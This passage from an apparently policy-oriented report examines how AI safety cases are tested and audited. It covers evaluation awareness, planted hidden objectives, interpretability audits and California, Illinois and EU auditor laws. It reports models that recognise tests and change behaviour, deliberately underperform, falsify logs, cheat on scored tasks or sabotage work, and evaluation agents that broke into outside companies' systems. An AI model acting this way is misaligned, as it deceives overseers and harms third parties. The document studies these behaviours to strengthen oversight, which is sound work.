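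The ordinary software is easier to review, and faults in it can be serious. The ONR study mentions a robot in which a failed calculation, recorded as "not a number", could cause uncontrolled acceleration. Static analysis can find such faults, as it found the timer fault in Stroud's industrial controller. A bug in the training software is harder to deal with because it may have affected the weights, so the developer may have to retrain the model after fixing it.

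The study also describes monitors, which keep an AI component within a limited set of safe states. If a monitor cuts the power to a robot arm when it exceeds a certain speed, a reviewer can verify that rule without understanding the neural network that moves the arm. Such rules are harder to write for a language model, because a simple program can't recognise a harmful answer as easily as an excessive speed. Developers therefore often use a second AI model as a filter, but that model is also hard to review. Permissions are simpler to verify. Engineers can use conventional methods to check that a model has no means of sending data outside the company's network, in which case it can't do so however it behaves.

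### Faults between the test cases

The ONR study warns that simple black-box testing cannot adequately cover a system with complex inputs, because it would take too many tests and faults may lie between inputs that pass. EDF's strain alarm had a fault like this, but once engineers knew that rounding caused it, they could work out exactly which ramps it affected. Engineers can rarely explain a neural network's faults this way.

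One of the study's examples is a T-shirt whose printed pattern prevents the image recognition system YOLOv2 from detecting the person wearing it. A tester could try thousands of photographs of people in ordinary clothes without discovering this failure. The study also criticises ISO 22737, an international standard for low-speed self-driving vehicles, which required only about five tests and excluded sensors based on machine learning.

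Statistical testing still works in principle, but it needs a realistic operational profile, and nobody has a stable one for a general-purpose model whose users keep finding new uses for it. Random tests can also miss failures that an attacker would find. If one message in a million gets a model to give dangerous help, 50,000 random tests will probably miss it. Although the failure rate is low, an attacker does not choose messages at random and needs to find only one that works.

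The 2021 study is mostly about robots and image recognition, but its warning applies at least as strongly to language models, whose correct behaviour is harder to define.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, whereas language models acquire a similar ability in training. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to identify which came from tests.

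The measure is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen example of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

Small choices in the method affect these figures. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. Every model also tended to rate text written by Claude models as more like real use, so a different mix of authors in the sample could change the ranking.

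Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether a task was a test, so if the models answered honestly, the figures are closer to an upper limit on what they would notice without being asked. A model that isn't asked may never consider whether a task is a test, and one that recognises a test may still behave the same way.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that recognising a test sometimes affected a model's behaviour. OpenAI's o3 occasionally wrote in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and this influenced how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests during a stage of o3's training intended to improve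 its abilities, although that stage included no training on alignment tasks.

The effect of later training is unclear. In a scenario that pushes the model to falsify a log, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7% of samples between the end of the abilities stage and release. Reasoning about graders and oversight also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had only stopped writing such reasoning down. In another scenario, where a high quiz score would block the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%.

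In *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic on the forum LessWrong doubts that the published transcripts show what Schoen and Nitishinskaya take them to show. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other research, by Knecht and colleagues (2026), which found that reasoning models' statements that they are in a test have little effect on their behaviour.

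*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model. The model's outputs mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Regulators should want to hear about a refusal like this as much as about a pass or a fail.

Fewer remarks about being tested are not necessarily a good sign either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Li and colleagues therefore treat such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Forkast reports that Apollo found them in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI cautioned in its system card, a safety report that accompanies a new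 model, that the drop could have a more worrying explanation.

More realistic tests may be the best remedy when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that GPT-5.2 correctly classified 99.72% of OpenAI's existing tests as tests, but only 5.12% of those made with the new method. It also classified about 5.38% of real users' inputs as tests, so it could hardly distinguish the new tests from real use.

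How often a model recognises tests could greatly affect how many tests a claim needs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 real case in 100, but never when it recognises a test. A tester needs about 300 unrecognised tests for a 95% chance of catching the misbehaviour. To get those 300, the tester has to run about 107,000 tests if the model recognises 99.72% of them, but only about 316 if it recognises 5.12%.

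Realistic tests probably work better for checking everyday behaviour than rare dangers. Few real conversations give a model the chance to sabotage a laboratory or help build a weapon, so testers usually have to invent those scenarios, and the model can more easily recognise invented scenarios as tests.

### Scores that depend on the scoring

A test can give a misleading number even when the model accepts it as what it appears to be. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on these tasks, and METR (2026) estimated its time horizon at 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how the results were scored.

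An example shows how scoring can matter this much. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks honestly, passes another 30 by cheating, and fails 25. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and 64% if the tester drops those 30 tasks. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the scoring choice decides whether tasks of this length are within the model's horizon. A safety case that relies on a model being unable to do a week's skilled work could pass on METR's lower estimate and fail on its higher one.

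The test questions can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was a standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

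At least 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, which could lower a perfect programmer's score by up to 16 percentage points. A model that had memorised the expected answers would lose fewer points. A regulator can't tell from the total score how much the faulty problems or memorisation affected it, so it should ask the developer for a sample of individual answers as well.

### Tests that did damage

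Testing an AI agent, a model that can operate a computer, can also harm people outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency.

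These incidents strongly support reviewing some parts of the system before testing it. The barrier between an agent and the internet is mostly ordinary software, with network rules and permissions that engineers can inspect. They do not need to understand the model to check whether it can reach an outside computer.

In a realistic test, the agent seems to have access to real systems, and the easiest way to achieve that is to give it real access. Because this can make the test itself dangerous, a test of a dangerous ability needs its own small safety case, covering what the agent could reach, who is watching, and how quickly they could stop it.

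### What auditors found with different access

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and see its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model calculates. In several experiments since 2025, researchers have compared the two by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known test of whether investigators can find an objective that a model conceals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring used for its training and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

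This is weak evidence that deeper access helps. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would still have a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The successful teams had both weights and training data, so their success doesn't show which was more useful.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a later test that gave the same task to AI agents. An agent with tools for conversation, interpretability and searching the training data succeeded 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. Anthropic had used the same task while developing the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

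*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder auditing exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. The auditors spent 160 person-hours studying transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring activations. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagging the three models that were not underperforming. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly.

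So white-box access did not solve the auditors' problem. Training was more useful, because a single correct example was enough to bring out the full ability of both underperforming models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for detecting it. The game may overstate the difficulty of detection, since the opposing team built the behaviour in directly, as a dishonest developer might, and accidental flaws could be easier to find.

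*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger comparison. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could name up to ten suspected behaviours each time.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary conversation | Access | Hidden behaviour found |
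|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| A second AI sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's part | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings for the model's own answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Results of an automated search for bad behaviour | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

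White-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the models that had the strongest training against confessing, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. This was partly because the auditing agent followed false leads, since models with activations adjusted towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent also failed to use good evidence. In one case, the tool's output pointed to competitive programming problems, which was directly relevant because the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions.

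These results depend as much on the auditor as on the access. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a skilled person might have made better use of the white-box tools. None of the tools searched the training data, a method that had been very useful in Anthropic's earlier game. The most successful black-box tools also require more than a public chat window, because the auditor has to control the exact text that the model continues. A regulator who asks only for black-box access should specify that it must include this control.

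Other studies also found black-box methods effective, within limits. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), the best black-box methods succeeded more than 90% of the time in two of the experiments. White-box tools did better than simple questioning but worse than the best black-box methods. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded mainly when a model openly used its planted bias in its written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79 between audit success and open use of the bias. The advantage of black-box methods may therefore shrink if future models write down less of what drives their answers.

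White-box access has also revealed flaws that black-box tests missed. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) adjusted a model's activations to test how much its decisions depended on a particular concept. This method often found substantial bias where ordinary input-output tests showed little, and a different black-box test then confirmed the risk.

### What interpretability adds before release

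Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal calculations represent. One of its simplest tools, the linear probe, multiplies each activation by a fitted number and adds up the results:

score = *v*₁*a*₁ + *v*₂*a*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*a*ₙ

If researchers have fitted the numbers well, a high score indicates that a concept such as deception is present. They can also add a multiple of such numbers to the model's activations (called steering) to see whether its behaviour changes.

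Some developers already do this before releasing a model. Anthropic used its auditing agents to help assess Claude 4 in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 show that changing the activations associated with recognising a test also changed safety-related behaviour. Developers can use this method to check whether good test results depend on the model recognising the test.

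*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. A tester could similarly have fed a false steering signal to a Volkswagen's software, but would first have had to know that the software used that signal to detect tests.

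Interpretability is still far from a design review. A clean MALPAS result covers every input to a procedure, whereas a low score from a deception probe covers only the inputs someone tried and the kind of deception the probe can detect. A high score can also be a false alarm. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, harmless habits such as overusing double negatives set off the probes, and the auditors found the results difficult to interpret and validate.

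Treutlein and colleagues tested how well a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit works when it relies only on behaviour. They prepared three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that did not. An automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to judge all five. He classified every model correctly and gave each of the three sabotaging models a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage the company.

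The automated system's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The system had usually flagged the individual conversations that exposed the other two, but they were hard to notice among thousands of others in its averages and summary. The researcher found these conversations by reading the ones with the worst scores. A regulator who receives only average scores could easily miss the same evidence.

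The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, and Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that behave better when they recognise an audit. Their result is therefore good evidence that the audit would catch open sabotage, but little evidence about whether it would catch concealed sabotage.

### The dispute over what counts as evidence

Someone who must decide today whether a model can be released could reasonably argue that behavioural testing is the only practical evidence. It works on any model that an outsider can query, and Li and colleagues designed their benchmark with this in mind. It also produced the best results in AuditBench. An interpretability tool that cannot reliably find a planted flaw is a poor basis for granting or refusing approval.

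Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need full access to a model's weights, activations and gradients, the last of which show how each weight affects the output. METR is also uneasy about relying on behaviour. It regards OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use and willingness to share incidents as a good sign. But it says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer bad tendencies, because the models may have learned to evade detection. Ruling this out, it says, requires deep access to internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide. METR is partly asking for training and incident records, which a company can supply without handing over the weights.

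Realistic black-box tests can provide good evidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary conversations, but they can't establish that it has no hidden objective. Experiments so far give little reason to think white-box tools can either. A developer whose safety case needs that claim would do better to rely on barriers that work even if the model has a hidden objective.

Feakins and colleagues, the safety engineers from York, want developers to begin with hazard analysis. A developer would list the ways the system could cause harm, remove or reduce each hazard during development, and record what risk remains and who has accepted it. To prevent a model from helping with chemical or biological weapons, for example, the developer might first look at the training data, which is too large to clean completely. It would then train the model to refuse, add further safeguards because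 that training is imperfect, and record the remaining risk. The group also criticises a published AI safety argument that has evidence for its claim of no new cyberattack risk but no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

The York critique is persuasive about missing hazards, but its proposals still depend heavily on tests. The group cites a finding by OpenAI and Apollo that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Those figures come from behavioural tests, so a model's awareness that it is being tested could affect them. Nobody can yet calculate from a training plan how a network will behave, as an engineer can calculate from a drawing how a thicker wall will change a building's strength.

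Hazard analysis is more useful for the parts that engineers can verify directly. Before a cybersecurity evaluation like the one in July 2026, a hazard log would need an entry for agents reaching external computers, a description of the barrier meant to stop them, and the name of the person responsible for checking that barrier.

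## Who checks AI safety cases in 2026

The person who checks an AI safety barrier usually works for the company that built it. In late 2026, outsiders examine some of the largest AI developers' work, but mostly at the developer's invitation. No US regulator has to accept a safety case before a developer trains or releases a model, whereas Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) must accept one before a reactor starts up.

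### What California's reporting law shows the state

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the state also receives assessments of the risks from models that developers use internally, and these assessments are exempt from public records requests.

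State officials see documents the developer wrote. The act gives them no right to run the model, read its code or commission a test. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty if a developer fails to publish what it must, makes false statements about its risks, or breaks its own framework. Honestly reporting a serious risk does not break the law. Developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger.

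In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Because the companies know the most about the technology, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and the government then verifies their claims.

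The argument is reasonable, but SB 53 gives the state few means of verification. The Carnegie group itself says California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

### Two laws about auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate the people who audit AI companies but do not require companies to hire an auditor.

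The first, SB 813, lets auditors apply for a voluntary official status as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the criteria. Applicants must show they can assess an AI system's risks, and they propose their own benchmarks and methods. The law doesn't specify whether they test the model, examine its internals or read documents.

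The second, AB 1405, makes registration compulsory from January 2029 for anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit". The bill text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it is mainly a process audit. The bill gives auditors no legal right to see the model, but their reports must describe any material gaps in evidence or access.

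Under AB 1405, the auditor reports deficiencies to the company and must suggest ways to correct each one where appropriate, but the law does not require the auditor to send the report to the state or the company to make the corrections. Under SB 813, designated auditors report to the state every year on their methods and on changes in their funding or governance, but not on their findings. The laws set stricter consequences for auditor misconduct than for deficiencies in the systems audited. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, and it must write procedures for suspending a designated auditor over conflicts of interest, misrepresentation or poor records.

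Companies still have a reason to commission an audit, because a court can consider it if somebody sues over harm caused by an AI system, though the audit does not settle the case. An early draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. That would have encouraged more companies to seek certification, but also protected a company whose auditor had missed a dangerous flaw.

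### The changes California is considering

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement them faster, bringing some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked a group of experts to recommend stronger rules, and their report came out in November. Under its recommendations, the state would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

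Licensed auditors would turn the standards into test procedures, have "sufficient access" to the models and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Giving regulators the findings would close the biggest gap in the September laws.

The word "sufficient" needs a definition. Without one, each auditor would have to negotiate access with a company that wants to release its model soon. Legislators could list what an auditor may demand, such as earlier versions of the model, training data, incident records, and control over the exact text the model continues. The best black-box tools in AuditBench needed that control over the text.

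The state could also order a developer to shut down a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. This power would be useful in an emergency but a poor substitute for checking beforehand, because evidence of an imminent disaster may appear only after the model has been running for some time.

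The legislature still has to pass these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

For now, California's strongest response to a failure may be a lawsuit. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week as the report, seeking to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A lawsuit may make other developers more careful, but a court will judge the safety measures only after they have failed.

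### Illinois and the European Union

In SB 315, Illinois went further than California by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are probably frequent enough to check things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release and how staff escalate a warning. They are less suitable for checking the models, because a developer may replace a model several times between audits.

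The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if it suspects a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. For this it can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

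An API, which lets other software send messages to a model, gives black-box access. Source code adds the training software and the programs around the model, but it is little help in predicting what the model will write. The article does not mention weights or activations. "Further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover them, though a developer might dispute that, and the Commission's evaluators would want the question settled before it became urgent.

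The Commission can do more about a bad finding than any of the American bodies can. Under Article 93 it can require a developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU also comes closest to asking for a safety case. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the code also requires an independent assessment in some circumstances. So an EU official may have a written argument, the results of an outside test, and the legal power to investigate further if the two conflict.

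### Government testers and the White House accord

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, depend on agreements with developers. They mostly test models, looking for dangerous abilities such as hacking and for ways around safeguards. A developer may give them early versions or remove some safeguards to help them test. If they find a problem, they tell the developer, who decides what to do about it. Neither can stop a release.

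Anyone can test a public chatbot without an agreement. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office did this in spring 2026. They got past the safeguards of four chatbots in under 12 hours each, but ran too few trials to estimate a failure rate.

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The government has not committed to act on the auditors' findings.

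The accord leaves companies a lot of room to choose between an audit of their safety practices, which may never involve testing a model, and tests of their models, which may reveal little about how the company makes decisions. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* points to other open questions, including who will fund the evaluators, how much access they will have and whom they will report to.

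Congress could answer some of these questions. A bill called the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law and has bipartisan support, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly endorsed the idea. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the agreements OpenAI announced with four organisations in November.

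| Evaluator | What it will examine | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some unreleased, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Testing and review of training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts | Two separate assessments, probably a mixture |
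| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training | Review of the tests |
| Goodfire | Models while they are being trained | Review of model internals |

Depending on the task, the evaluators can see saved versions of the model, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the engineers responsible. This is much more access than the Canadian regulator first had at Darlington, where many of the documents did not exist. Training data helped auditors in Anthropic's experiments with planted flaws.

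A developer's safety case may rest on thousands of results from its own tests. Someone outside the company, such as Transluce, needs to check whether those tests resemble real use, whether the model detected that it was being tested, and whether the program that graded the answers did so correctly.

When an independent assessor finds a problem, the main consequence is publicity. OpenAI says it wants independent assessors to report publicly, but it still decides whether to delay a release or change a safeguard. Goodfire will publish its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Informing those researchers may be the quickest way to fix a problem during training, but it makes Goodfire partly a consultant.

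Evaluators can depend on a company for computing and models as well as access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR spent them on a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. Without the credits, METR, a small non-profit, might have had to read far fewer of the agents' messages. A regulator could reduce this dependence by paying for the computing itself and having another developer's model repeat part of the analysis.

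In October, before the agreements were signed, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, embedded evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations, so staff need written rules on what they may say.

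METR also reviews developers' written arguments, which is closer to what a nuclear regulator does with a safety case. In 2025 it reviewed a report by Anthropic on the risk that Anthropic's models would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but criticised parts of the reasoning. Such criticism is useful even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion, because the developer can improve the argument before the next model, which may pose a higher risk.

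### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case for a frontier training run. This would address part of the York engineers' complaint that most AI safety cases are written after the model exists.

Requiring a safety case before training would also change what a reviewer can check. Nobody can test a model before training it, so the case would have to rely on tests of earlier models, forecasts of the new model's capabilities, and the barriers around the computers it will train on. The barriers are the strongest part because engineers can inspect and test them in advance. The forecasts are weaker, and the argument no longer holds if the model becomes more capable than forecast during training. The case should therefore name the measurements at which the developer would pause training.

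A regulator who approved such a case would have more leverage than one who first saw the model a week before release. By then the developer has already spent the money and announced the release date, just as Ontario Hydro had already built the power station.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors accept much of what the company tells them without checking it, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they accept less without checking and examine the whole organisation, including its security, internal use of AI and safety decision-making.

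Level 1 matches current best practice, and the group recommends it as a starting point for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. The group wants the leading developers to reach it soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that this level should be robust enough to support an international treaty. The group says levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

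This scale measures access and trust, so a reader cannot infer from a high level which flaws the auditor could have found. An auditor might prove that a company had concealed nothing and still be unable to say whether the company's model had a hidden objective, because the company does not know either. The level is most informative about claims that depend on honest records, such as which safeguards were running on a given day.

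The group also wants auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. Nuclear regulators reached much the same position on software versions. Withdrawing outdated findings matters more for AI, where a developer may adjust a model or the software around it every few weeks.

Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain from a larger market for audits. They also know better than most what access an auditor needs. They recommend paying for independent checks on auditors, which would make their own work harder.

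### How many people it takes

The organisations involved are small. The Decoder reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Miles Brundage founded to promote audits, was aiming for $13 million to cover 14 staff. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with over 100 technical staff.

The number of staff a checking body needs depends mostly on how deeply it reviews each safety case. Suppose it covers the six companies that signed the White House accord, and each releases four important models or updates a year. That makes 24 reviews a year. If one person works 1,800 hours a year, the body would need roughly the following staff.

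| Depth of review | Hours per release | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|
| Read the developer's reports and question its engineers | 400 | 5 |
| Run independent tests and check a sample of the software and records | 4,000 | 53 |
| Spend as long as the NRC does on a reactor design | 180,000 | 2,400 |

The first two figures for hours are guesses. Auditors in the UK institute's exercise on underperforming models spent 240 hours on five small cases and still classified most of them wrongly, so 400 hours is unlikely to be enough to find a concealed flaw. No existing body could carry out the reactor-style review in the third row, and the model would be obsolete before the review was half finished.

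Embedding five people at each of the six companies would take 30 people, however many models the companies released, and they would not have to relearn the system each time. But they would probably be less independent after a year in the same office, and five people can't cover every subject. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, described by Jefferson Public Radio, call for experts in areas from cybersecurity and physical safety to privacy and mental health, and for auditors to examine a company's incentives as well as its technology.

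Any of these bodies would hire from the same small group of specialists as the companies they check. AB 1405 forbids an auditor's staff from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it. Earlier drafts would also have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final law does not. Dropping that ban makes it easier to recruit auditors, who may see the work as a route into a better-paid job, but harder to be sure that they are not thinking about that job when they write the report.

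### Should the company pay its auditor?

Most of these plans rely on private auditors, and critics expect auditors to please the companies that hire them. These companies want quick, cheap audits that do not delay their products, while the people who would benefit from slower audits do not hire the auditors.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, said evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Rif Saurous, a METR employee, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This admission goes against Saurous's own interest, so it deserves some weight.

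There are bad precedents in finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could shop among rating agencies for the rating they wanted. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

Shopping can make a group of fairly good auditors nearly useless. Suppose each of five auditors has an 80% chance of catching a particular flaw, and that their chances are independent. If the state assigns one of them, the flaw slips through 20% of the time. If the company can hire all five privately and publish only the best report, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is

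1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the company has to publish all five reports, the flaw goes undetected only when every auditor misses it, which happens about 3 times in 10,000. Real auditors would probably miss some of the same things, which would make the true rate higher. Still, the calculation supports the request that more than 200 researchers and evaluators made in a letter in September, that companies give several groups access and full editorial control.

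Defenders of private auditors reply that the alternative is often no check at all. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments alone may lack the necessary expertise, capacity and speed, and that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under strict terms. To control the conflict of interest, they propose public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. If auditors can lose their licences for poor reports, they also have a stronger reason to risk angering a client.

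Koivula and Tlaie offer Germany's TÜV associations as a better precedent than Arthur Andersen. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, business owners set up an association to inspect boilers, and it grew into a respected system of safety inspection. The precedent is encouraging about auditors' independence but less so about their methods, because AI auditors have no test comparable to raising a boiler's pressure to see whether it holds.

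California's laws allow a company to pay its auditor, provided the fee does not depend on the result. But the company can still hire a more agreeable auditor the next year. The November report therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors. Anthropic has endorsed another proposal, in which companies and governments would pay evaluators from a common fund.

Some of the best evidence on such reforms comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned pollution auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully than auditors the plants chose and paid, and the plants they audited then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. It also worked because somebody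 could measure the pollution again, which is harder with an AI model's hidden tendencies.

Who chooses the auditor seems to matter more than who pays. Reactor designers pay the NRC by the hour, but they can't take their application to a friendlier regulator. Staff who depend on a company for their careers can feel pressure to go easy on it even when no auditor is paid, as Boeing's did over the 737 MAX. A state that assigned auditors, received their full reports and repeated a few audits at random would remove much of the conflict of interest, even if companies paid for all the audits.

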